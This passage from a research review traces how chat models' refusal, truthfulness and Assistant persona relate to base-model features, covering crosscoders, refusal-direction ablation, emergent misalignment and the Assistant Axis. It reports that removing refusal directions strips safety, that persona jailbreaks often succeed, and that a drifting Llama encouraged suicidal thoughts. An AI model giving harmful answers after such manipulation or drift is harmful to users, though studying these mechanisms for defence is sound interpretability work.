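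A researcher could instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the base model and look for a latent that matches the chat feature. But failing to find one is weak evidence that the base model lacks the feature. In one test, two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents.

### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder, introduced in 2025, builds the search into the training. It arranges its latents in groups of three (a shared latent, a base latent and a chat latent), so that a concept with different triggers in the two models need not split into two "exclusive" latents. Each has its own encoder, but the group has only one decoder direction per model. Leaving out the constant offsets, the reconstructions are

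ĥ(base) = Σᵢ (fᵢ(shared) + fᵢ(base)) dᵢ(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σᵢ (fᵢ(shared) + fᵢ(chat)) dᵢ(chat)

The shared latent can fire when both models use the concept on a token. If only the chat model uses it, the chat latent can fire alone, with the same chat direction as the shared latent.

Because the usual penalty does not favour the shared latent over the other two together, the researchers multiplied the penalty on the base and chat latents by a weight η greater than 1:

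penalty = Σᵢ [fᵢ(shared) (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖) + η (fᵢ(base) ‖dᵢ(base)‖ + fᵢ(chat) ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)]

The earlier refusal example shows the effect. Both models have the feature on 100 tokens, only the chat model on 20 and only the base model on 10. With directions of length 1 and η = 2, the value the researchers used, the penalties are as follows:

| | Using the shared latent | Using only the base and chat latents |
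| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 common tokens | 100 × (1 + 1) = 200 | 2 × 100 × (1 + 1) = 400 |
| 20 chat-only tokens | 2 × 20 = 40 | 40 |
| 10 base-only tokens | 2 × 10 = 20 | 20 |
| Total | 260 | 460 |

Training now clearly favours the solution that recognises the common feature. The researcher can then measure how much the feature's use has changed by dividing the number of tokens on which the chat latent fires by the number on which the shared latent fires. Here that ratio is 20 / 100 = 0.2. A high ratio means the chat model often uses the feature where the base model does not.

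### Where the refusal latents lead

The researchers trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens from the Pile and the LMSYS chat logs. Group 10615 has a ratio of about 0.2. Its chat latent fires most strongly on the assistant's refusals in the chat logs, and its base latent fires most strongly on refusals in the Pile, both in question-and-answer text and in replies to requests. Group 14643 also fires on the assistant's refusals, but its base latent fires on legal and medical disclaimers. The chat model's refusals thus seem to combine several ways of declining or hedging that were already in the base model.

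A base model can learn to refuse without the chatbot transcripts that Gemma may have seen. The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so the base latents respond to refusals that people wrote. A comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* adds that Pythia 12B, a base model trained only on the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a prompt describing a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand.

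Other groups with high ratios relate more closely to the assistant's identity. Two concern willingness to help, and four detect the word "Assistant" or the end of a user's prompt. One group with a high ratio on the base side marks the end of an exchange between a user and an assistant. Its base latent fires mostly on the line break before the next "User:", while its chat latent fires mostly on a special end token that, for the base model, marks only the end of a document. A standard crosscoder could easily make these look like two unrelated features.

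The evidence for these family trees comes from reading the strongest examples. The researchers read chat logs for the chat latents and the Pile for the base latents, so some of the contrast in triggers reflects the different texts. The design also doesn't force a group's two directions to be alike. The case would be stronger if the researchers showed that the directions point the same way and that steering the base model with its own direction produces refusals. Still, the search gave readable results, while a simpler one did not. In the simpler search, the researchers took interpretable exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder and looked up the five latents with the closest base directions, but couldn't interpret the latents they found.

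They found no wholly new latent. For every chat latent that fired, the shared latent in its group fired on more tokens. However, they tried only η = 2 and suspect a smaller value might reveal new features.

The penalty is a reason to take that suspicion seriously. Suppose a feature is active on 120 tokens in the chat model and does not exist in the base model. Representing it with the chat latent adds 2 × 120 = 240 to the penalty. Training can get the same reconstruction with a penalty of 120 by activating the shared latent and shrinking the group's base direction to zero. The ratio would then be 0, as if nothing had changed. A search for new features with this tool therefore has to check the decoder lengths as well as the ratio, and finding none by ratio alone is weak evidence that none exist.

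### Changed correlations between features

The researchers propose that an old feature starts to fire in new places because post-training changes which features occur together. In web text, people answer some harmful questions and decline some harmless ones, so a feature for harm and a feature for "I cannot" are only loosely linked. Training an assistant to refuse harmful requests strengthens that link. The "I cannot" feature then fires wherever the harm feature does, including on many tokens where it was inactive before.

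They tested the idea by deliberately changing one correlation. They fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 passages that end in "blue" and 1,000 that end in "green". They trained another copy on the same passages but swapped the colour in half of them, so that either colour was equally likely to follow a given context. Neither copy had to learn a new concept. Yet a standard crosscoder trained on the two copies found a latent exclusive to each copy, and both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green". The latents' decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

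When the crosscoder compared the swapped copy with the original Gemma, it again found a blue-and-green latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model. This time its closest match, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, was a shared latent. The same pattern appeared in a crosscoder for a real base and chat model, where exclusive latents tended to have closer matches elsewhere in the dictionary than shared latents did. Changed correlations could also help explain why Claude's base and chat models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

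To see whether real post-training changes correlations, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, using one SAE for each. They picked out two sets of latents in each SAE. The refusal set was more active on 84 prompts that invite the answer "I cannot" than on 84 that invite "Yes". The harm set was more active on 250 harmful prompts than on 250 harmless ones. They then divided the number of latents in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.19 for the base model and 0.39 for the chat model, so the refusal and harm sets overlap about twice as much after post-training.

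The rise fits the theory, but the measurement is rough. The score depends on how many latents qualify for each set, and two random halves of a dictionary would score 0.33. Without a chance baseline for each SAE, part of the rise could come from differences between the two dictionaries. The colour experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what they had changed. It shows that a changed correlation can create false exclusive latents, but it doesn't show how many exclusive latents in a real chat model arose that way.

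### Does a base model's dictionary still work on the chat model?

If post-training mostly gives old features new triggers, an SAE trained only on the base model should still describe the chat model. In an early test on Mistral 7B in 2024, researchers replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The chat model's prediction loss on web text rose from 1.70 to 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model, and to 1.80 with one trained on the base model. Removing the activations raised it to 10.37. The researchers excluded a small share of tokens with abnormally large activations, on which the base-model SAE failed. A base-model SAE also failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in post-training.

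Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They measured the share of variation in the activations that the base SAE failed to explain. Giving the base model chat logs instead of web text raised this share by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

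This is good evidence that post-training leaves most of the model's features in place, and Marks and colleagues cite results of this kind in support of the persona selection model. It is much weaker evidence about the assistant's identity, because common features account for most of the total variation. A new feature that fired on one token in a thousand and made up 5% of the variation there would add 0.005% to the unexplained total, too little for any of these tests to detect.

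Galichin and colleagues also looked at the tokens on which the two models differ most, which made up 13 to 17% of the web text they used. At these tokens, only 10 to 50% of the active latents were the same in both models. They call this "feature drift", meaning that the chat model activates different latents from the same dictionary. But the base SAE's error on the chat model's activations was 30 to 70% as large as the whole difference between the models. Some of that error would occur with any SAE, and some could come from features the base model never had.

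Refusal was their test case. They computed the chat version of Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction at layer 15 by the usual method of subtracting average activations, then tried to rebuild it from 64 latents of the base SAE. One version used the latents that harmful prompts activate most in the chat model, and the other used the latents that the same prompts activate most in the base model. Only five latents appeared in both sets.

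| | Latents picked from the chat model | Latents picked from the base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine with the true refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts after removing the rebuilt direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after adding the rebuilt direction | about 50% | under 5% |

Removing the direction built from the first list undid the chat model's safety about as well as removing the true direction. So directions from the base model's dictionary can control refusal in the chat model, as long as they are the ones the chat model uses. This is the expected result if refusal is newly triggered.

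However, a cosine of 0.51 means that the old latents account for only about a quarter of the true direction's squared length. The rest could be new or could come from old latents outside the chosen 64. Galichin and colleagues also read the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a plain line break, and this difference in format may be part of why the lists overlap so little.

### Truthfulness carries over, refusal only partly

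Another check, which doesn't use dictionaries, comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). They computed directions separately in a base model and its post-trained versions, then tried the base model's directions in the post-trained versions and vice versa. Their main example was Llama 3.1 8B, which they compared with one version that had only supervised fine-tuning and another that had completed post-training.

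The truthfulness direction was the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. When applied to the fully post-trained model, the base model's direction classified statements almost as well as that model's own direction, and sometimes better. On statements about which country a city is in, for example, the base direction was right 95.9% of the time and the post-trained model's own direction 94.7%. Across six sets of statements, their accuracy never differed by more than four percentage points. The base direction also steered the model between the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE" just as well, so post-training seems to have left this feature unchanged.

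Refusal behaved differently. The table gives the percentage of 100 requests that each version refused.

| | No steering | Own refusal direction | Base model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests, direction added: fine-tuned only | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Harmless requests, direction added: fully post-trained | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Harmful requests, direction removed: fine-tuned only | 99 | 79 | 99 |
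| Harmful requests, direction removed: fully post-trained | 98 | 1 | 95 |

The base model's refusal direction could still cause refusals after supervised fine-tuning, but barely did after the later stages. Removing it had almost no effect on either model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. *Base LLMs refuse too* had already shown through steering experiments that the reverse transfer, from chat model to base model, works.

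The base direction had little effect on refusal even in the base model, so this result may not mean the feature is new. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing the direction lowered this to 17%. When a model mostly complies, subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones may yield a direction that represents harm more than refusal.

A deeper problem is that the subtraction finds only what harmful prompts activate in each model. If the base model has a refusal feature that fires on a character in a novel but not on a request for bomb-making instructions, the subtraction will miss it. If chat training then made harmful requests activate that existing feature, we would see the same low similarity and failed transfer as if training had created a new one. The low cosine that Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo is ambiguous in the same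 way. Galichin and colleagues got the same failure when they chose latents by the base model's response to harmful prompts, but much better results from the same dictionary when they chose by the chat model's response.

Treating refusal as a single direction may make the comparison even less clear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along four distinct directions produces refusals in different styles. The chat model could inherit some of these directions from the base model and gain others in post-training. On present evidence, the best account of refusal in recent open models is that post-training connected old ways of declining to a new set of requests and may have added to those ways of declining, whereas truthfulness needed no such reconnection.

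### The toxic persona feature

The clearest case of tracing a feature for a kind of character, rather than for a behavior such as refusal, is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's base model and its pretraining text. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, ranked the latents by how much their activation rose on 44 test questions, and steered with the top 1,000.

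Wang and colleagues named the latent with the strongest effect, number 10 in their ranking, the "toxic persona" latent. It made the ordinary chat model answer like a comically evil character, and steering against it suppressed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models. In the base model, the latent fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In the chat model, it fires on "jailbreak" prompts that tell the assistant to become someone else, and it distinguishes these well even from other kinds of jailbreak.

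They also found a reason why training would activate the latent. When they activated it artificially, with no other change to the model, the model became better at predicting the bad advice in the training data. Training could therefore reduce the loss by making a villain already learned in pretraining more active, which also brought out the villain's other traits.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar latents in four open chat models. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each latent responded, and the top documents were often about villains, manipulation and domination. The same fine-tuning made latents for the assistant's identity less active. In a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23%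 to 1.7%.

Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material led them to give misaligned answers up to 10% of the time. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role instead of creating one. The developers have not published the models' pretraining data, so the study used web documents as a stand-in. These documents show what kind of text could have shaped a latent, but they can't show which text actually shaped it.

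The toxic persona is a strong example of an old feature with new triggers, since Wang and colleagues examined it in the base model directly. But both studies explain how a finished assistant goes wrong after brief further training, and they do not show that the ordinary assistant came about in the same way. Marks and colleagues mention a closer parallel, which is that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa and for computer-controlled video game characters are commonly active while an AI assistant is talking to a user.

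### Are reused features easier to see?

Nearly every successful trace in this literature leads back to pretraining, but this may reflect the limits of the tools as much as how the models work. Marks and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, although it weakens the case for their own theory. If features inherited from pretraining are easier to interpret than features learned from scratch, researchers will keep finding the inherited ones and missing the others.

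Several steps can bias the search toward features the base model already had. An SAE trained on the base model has no latent for anything that arose later, so the search for the toxic persona could only have found an old feature. Wang and colleagues note that crosscoders may be needed after longer training, and Vetter and colleagues say they may be needed to find new features. But crosscoders are also biased toward shared latents, and the tied crosscoder adds a second bias toward them. Labeling can introduce the same bias. A latent that fires on villains or legal disclaimers is easy to label, but a feature that first arose in post-training may match no familiar theme, and a researcher who picks out the readable latents will miss it.

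Researchers could measure the bias by testing their tools on a feature deliberately trained into a model. Marks and colleagues cite work in which small pretrained models seem to have gained new abilities after fine-tuning on hard chess puzzles. Researchers could compare such a model with its base, do the same for a model trained to use an old feature in a new setting, and check whether their tools find both changes equally often. If the tools usually miss the chess features, then failing to find new features in chat models is only weak evidence that none exist.

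A more direct test of the assistant's identity would replace the chat model's activations at one layer with a base-model SAE's reconstruction of them, then ask the model who it is. The Mistral test came close to this, and the base SAE did about as well as the chat SAE even on the chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions. But it measured average prediction loss, to which the few words about being an AI contribute almost nothing. If the model still gave its usual answer, inherited directions would be enough to carry the assistant's identity through that layer. If the answer changed, but an SAE trained on the chat model with an equally large error preserved it, the part the base SAE failed to reconstruct would be the place to look for something new.

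## Comparing whole characters instead of single features

A dictionary splits each activation into many small parts, and the Assistant may be a combination of parts that don't stand out individually. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared whole characters instead. They recorded a chat model's average activation while it played each of 275 roles, did the same for its default Assistant, and measured how the Assistant differs from those roles. They then looked for the same difference in base models.

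### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers used the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The roles range from editor and consultant to ghost, bard and hive. For each role, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five instructions telling the model to act the part. Under each instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. For the default Assistant, the model answered the questions with no instruction or with a neutral one, such as to respond as itself.

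Models don't always take on a role completely, so a second language model sorted the answers. An answer counted as full role-play if the model never mentioned being an AI, and as partial role-play if it called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. For each role with at least ten answers of each kind, Lu and colleagues computed one vector for full role-play and one for partial by averaging the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of those answers.

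They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variation | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Roles at one end of the first component | bohemian, trickster, bard | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | ghost, hermit, wraith |
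| Roles at the other end | engineer, analyst, researcher | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The first component is much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlate above 0.92 between models. The default Assistant's vector was not included in the analysis, but it falls at the professional end of this component, to within 3% of the full range. On the other leading components, it lies nearer the middle.

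The Assistant Axis itself is a simple subtraction, like the one researchers use to find a refusal direction:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the vectors for full role-play

At the middle layer, the axis's cosine with the first component is above 0.71 in every model. One reason for the match may be that the component analysis included the vectors for partial role-play. At least 102 roles in each model contributed vectors for both full and partial role-play, so the vectors vary partly by whether the answers mention being an AI. The axis contains a similar contrast by design, because full role-play excludes any mention of being an AI.

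Steering the models along the axis confirmed that it affects which character speaks. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally. Steering further away often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Without steering, jailbreaks that assign the models a harmful persona worked 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant made these jailbreaks work much less often.

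### Steering base models with the chat model's axis

To find out whether the axis predates post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from two chat models and added it to the activations of the matching base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them the start of a self-description to continue. Three openings were about the speaker's purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to"), and two were about character ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). The researchers generated 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

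With steering towards the Assistant, more of the speakers were therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and far fewer had a spiritual or religious purpose. More speakers described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful, harmless human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

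The evidence that the human part of the character was inherited is stronger than the evidence that being an AI was added later. The ten categories for a speaker's purpose include coaching, medicine and family roles, but there is no category for an AI or a chatbot. A speaker who claimed to be a chatbot would probably have been counted as "other". The researchers chose the categories after summarising the continuations, so they would probably have noticed if chatbots had been common, but they don't report how many there were.

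The openings also make a human speaker more likely, because "My job is to" usually introduces a person with a job. Base models can represent artificial assistants too, since Claude 3 Sonnet's base model had a latent for smartphone assistants. The same steering might have produced a helpful machine if the text had started with an opening such as "I am a computer program that".

Steering also can't show whether a base model uses the direction when it isn't being steered, as the false claim about bakers' ovens in *Delta-Crosscoder* illustrated. Lu and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much of the change would occur when steering equally strongly in any direction.

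### Two models reading the same text

The second test measures a base model's activations without steering. Lu and colleagues ran the role-played answers from Gemma 2 27B's chat version through its base version, then repeated the averaging and the component analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the two models' vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99. They take this as a sign that the main differences between characters were already in the base model.

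But the chat model had written all the text. When it plays a pirate, it produces pirate talk, and a base model reading that text will represent it as a pirate's. The result shows that both models represent the differences between the characters' finished responses in nearly the same way. The base model might not arrange the characters along the same line if it were writing their words itself. The default Assistant also lies at one end of the base model's first component, but the base model was reading the Assistant's own answers, so this doesn't show that it represented such a character before reading them.

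The cosines above 0.99 are weaker evidence than they look, because activations tend to have a large part in common whatever the text. Suppose each role vector has a shared part of length 10 and a perpendicular, role-specific part of length 1. Two vectors with unrelated specific parts would still have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99. The paper doesn't give the cosines between vectors for different roles, which would show how much of the match is specific to each role. The components are better evidence, because the analysis subtracts the average vector before computing them.

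(The appendix seems to have swapped the headings on its lists of roles for the two Gemma models, since the "base" list repeats the chat model's list from the main text. This doesn't affect the argument, because in both lists the first component runs from bohemians and bards to engineers.)

In its shorter announcement of the research, Anthropic reports a stronger result, that the researchers extracted the Assistant Axis from base models as well as chat models and the axes looked very similar. In the paper, the axes come from the chat models. The base-model analysis covers only Gemma and compares principal components. The announcement also doesn't mention that the chat model wrote the text used in this analysis. It may be a loose summary of the analysis, or it may refer to a comparison that the paper leaves out.

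The January abstract of *The Assistant Axis* also stated that the axis is present in base models, but the abstract of the later conference version omits this claim. The omission isn't a retraction, since authors shorten abstracts for many reasons, but the paper's experiments don't support the announcement's wording.

### What a cleaner test would need

A cleaner test would use text that the chat model didn't write. Researchers could have the base model continue interviews in which a pirate, a therapist and an AI assistant each answer the 240 questions, then compute role vectors from its continuations. They could also run human-written dialogue through both models, so that neither has the advantage of processing text in its own style.

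A base model has no default speaker, so researchers would then have to choose a substitute for the default Assistant. They could use an AI assistant in a script, or the average of many unnamed speakers. These could give quite different axes, so a study should report both. It should also include a base model whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, to rule out the possibility that the axis was learned from earlier chatbots.

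If the base model's axis matched the chat model's even on text the base model wrote, that would be good evidence that the chat model inherited its axis. If they matched only on the chat model's text, the similarity would probably come from the text. If they matched partially, researchers could split the chat model's axis into the part that lies along the base model's axis and the remainder, then steer with each. If only the remainder made the chat model more likely to call itself an AI, this would support the view that post-training added the AI identity to a helpful character the base model already had.

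### Persona drift

Projecting a chat model's activations onto the axis measures how close the model is to its default character throughout a conversation. Lu and colleagues used Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each simulated user held 100 conversations with a model on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI.

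The models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code, and mostly stayed there while helping with writing. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well towards the role-playing end, although nobody had asked them to play a role. The researchers call this persona drift.

Much of the movement seems to be a reaction to what the user has just written, rather than the slow slide the name suggests. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away.

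A model can also return to the Assistant character after leaving it. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and it answered a series of unethical requests. After some ordinary how-to questions, its activations were back in the Assistant's range. It then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, found that a model's earlier answers also affect its character. They used a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to speak as a conscious being. As a model processes a conversation, it stores information from earlier tokens for later ones to use. The researchers shifted this stored information towards the Assistant by about 15%, only at the tokens of the model's own answers and in layers 32 to 47. Asked "who are you?" ten times each, the unedited model always called itself a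 "ghost in the machine" and the edited model always called itself a language model. This covers only one conversation, but it suggests that a model takes its current character partly from its record of the character it has been playing.

Another small experiment kept the model near the Assistant end of the axis only during its own turns. Its activations during the user's turns hardly changed. The axis seems to describe the user during those turns, so a low value there doesn't mean the model has lost its character.

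Models are more likely to behave harmfully when they move away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues had the models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the models answered the question harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted away from the Assistant until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

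The researchers could prevent much of this with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to the activation. If the projection is above 5, the activation stays the same. Capping several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

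Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards the Assistant's region of persona space but ties it there only loosely. The capping results are good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour, since only the activations changed. How loosely current models are tied is less certain, because the study used simulated users and three models from 2024 and 2025 that ran without extended reasoning and are smaller than the leading ones.

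### Replications and limits of the axis

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, almost the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs, so the axis doesn't depend on the full set of roles and questions. Because they used the same model and procedure, the match is better evidence that the axis can be measured reliably than that it has been interpreted correctly.

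They then repeated the procedure in 30 other languages. The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. The axes from two Swahili runs had a cosine similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains only part of the difference. The pattern persisted when they used a method designed for persona vectors, which represent single traits. They conclude that the model doesn't have one Assistant representation for all languages.

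Languages with a larger share of web pages tended to have axes closer to the English one (rank correlation 0.774), although Chinese was an exception at 0.621. We would expect this if pretraining text shaped the axis. But languages that are common on the web are probably also common in post-training data, and Yoo and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations without the training data. The quality of the role-play may also contribute, since the model played roles fully in 82% of answers in languages with a large web presence but only 38% in those with the smallest. Nobody checked the machine translations.

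Other results show that the axis doesn't capture everything about a model's character or beliefs. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on different descriptions of AI users. All four resulting models moved away from the Assistant end, and the one trained on an antisocial description moved furthest. Capping reversed this movement, but the models still endorsed the claims from their training almost every time, so their new beliefs evidently didn't depend on the movement.

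Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that a single straight direction represents the whole Assistant, and expect that part of it is in the model's weights but not explicit in the activations.

### What role-played characters keep of the Assistant

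Qwen was instructed to be a debugger but replied that it was a language model, which suggests that a role may be added to the Assistant instead of replacing it. Danilov and colleagues examined this in August 2026 using sparse autoencoders on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. They compared the model answering emotional messages as itself, answering them as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing stories in which a character expressed an emotion.

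The researchers kept features that fired often, varied between settings and had a consistent effect when steered, which left 108 at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. Only eight of these at layer 9, five at layer 17 and two at layer 22 made other speakers more like the Assistant. Four of the eight at layer 9 made the model stop playing the role and comment on how it would play the part or write the story. Most of the five at layer 17 added a single habit, such as comforting the user. As a control, the researchers tested 50 random directions at each layer, and none made a speaker more like the Assistant.

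A comparison of which features are present in each setting shows role-play in the middle:

| Features present in both settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Role-play and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The Assistant's trait and identity features also remained active during role-play. A feature for validating the user's emotions fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every persona. An early feature for being an AI fired in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. In stories, every trait and identity feature except this early AI feature fired in at most 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played personas keep a core of Assistant features that story characters lack. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the Assistant and role-play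 shared 45, 27 and 34 features at three depths, while the Assistant and stories shared 0, 2 and 4.

Part of this contrast may come from the task. In the Assistant and role-play settings, a user writes an emotional message, while in the story setting the user only asks for a story and expresses no feelings to validate. Some of the "core" could therefore consist of features for answering a person, whichever character is speaking. A fairer comparison would have the model write a story in which a character replies to the same emotional messages.

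The counts also exclude features that were about equally active in all six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and stories), which the researchers removed using a normalised entropy limit of 0.95. A feature that is always on for the Assistant and the personas but off in stories scores log 5 / log 6, or 0.90, and is kept, while one that is always on in all six scores 1 and is removed. If post-training had given the model a sense of being the Assistant that stays active even while the model writes fiction, this filter would have removed it, much as a crosscoder's constant offset would hide it.

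Another group of features distinguishes the ordinary Assistant from a speaker immersed in a character, a state Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. One of its features fires in 4% of Assistant samples, 45% of English teacher samples, at least 97% of samples for the other personas, and all of the story samples. Suppressing it brings back the Assistant's usual way of speaking. The researchers found no separate feature for that way of speaking, which may simply be how the model writes when it isn't immersed in a character.

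The immersive features may also help explain persona drift. In the Assistant setting, the same feature fired in 23% of samples where the user was stressed and 16% where the user was angry. In longer emotional conversations, it was strongly active in Gemma from the first turn. A similar feature in Llama started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. Whether drift is sudden or gradual may therefore depend on the model.

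The study examines only chat models, so it can't show where any of these features came from. A core could survive role-play because post-training built a speaker that underlies every role, or because the model inherited a character from pretraining and treats "You are Poppy" as a request for that character to act.

The study supplies specific directions to look for in the base model. The immersive features are good candidates for inheritance, because a base model has to continue a lot of fiction. If the base version of Gemma 3 4B already has them, their directions should be active when it reads novels. To test the Assistant features, researchers could have the base model write a dialogue between a person and a talking dog. If those features' directions are active during the dog's lines, they probably represent something general about answering another speaker, which the model learned in pretraining.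 If they are inactive there but active when the base model writes lines for a fictional computer or a help-desk worker, the Assistant's core may come from such characters.

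## Finding when in training the change happens

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version shows the total effect of post-training, but not which stage produced a change, because supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning may all come between the two models. A later stage can also reverse the effect of an earlier one. Suppose a feature for flattering the user has an average strength of 0.2 in a base model. Supervised fine-tuning raises it to 0.9 because the example answers are agreeable, and preference training then lowers it to 0.3. A researcher with only the first and last models would see a slight increase and conclude that post-training had hardly affected flattery.

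To follow a change, researchers need checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training. Most companies keep theirs private, but the developers of OLMo publish checkpoints from pretraining and from each stage of post-training. Researchers can retrain one SAE on successive checkpoints, as in stage-wise diffing, or look for the same direction in each checkpoint. They could also test checkpoints to find when a model starts to show preferences while writing the user's turn, as Claude did in the coin-flip test.

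### Four traits in 17 checkpoints

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tried to extract persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait. The checkpoints ran from 4.2 billion tokens to 6.1 trillion, with ten in the first 126 billion.

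With a chat model, researchers can simply instruct it to be evil, then to be harmless, and subtract the average activations. For the base model, the team instead wrote descriptions of a man called Alex for it to continue. In one, Alex wants only to make others suffer. In its opposite, he has a strong ethical compass and likes to help. After the description comes an unfinished sentence, such as one about Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The extraction then has three steps:

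1. The model continues 20 such sentences, each with five pairs of opposite descriptions.
2. GPT-4.1-mini scores every continuation from 0 to 100, once for whether it expresses the intended character and once for coherence. The team keeps only continuations that pass 50 on both.
3. For each kind of description, the team averages the activations at one layer over the words the model wrote. The persona vector v is the average for the evil Alex minus the average for the harmless one.

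To test a vector, they steered with

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model they are steering, and c sets the dose. If activations have a typical length of 40 and c is 0.5, steering adds a vector of length 20. Activation lengths change a great deal during pretraining, so without μ the same dose could be overwhelming at one checkpoint and negligible at another. The team used a dose of 0.5 for three of the traits and 0.3 for humour, so these are strong interventions. They measured how much steering raised the trait score on 20 neutral situations.

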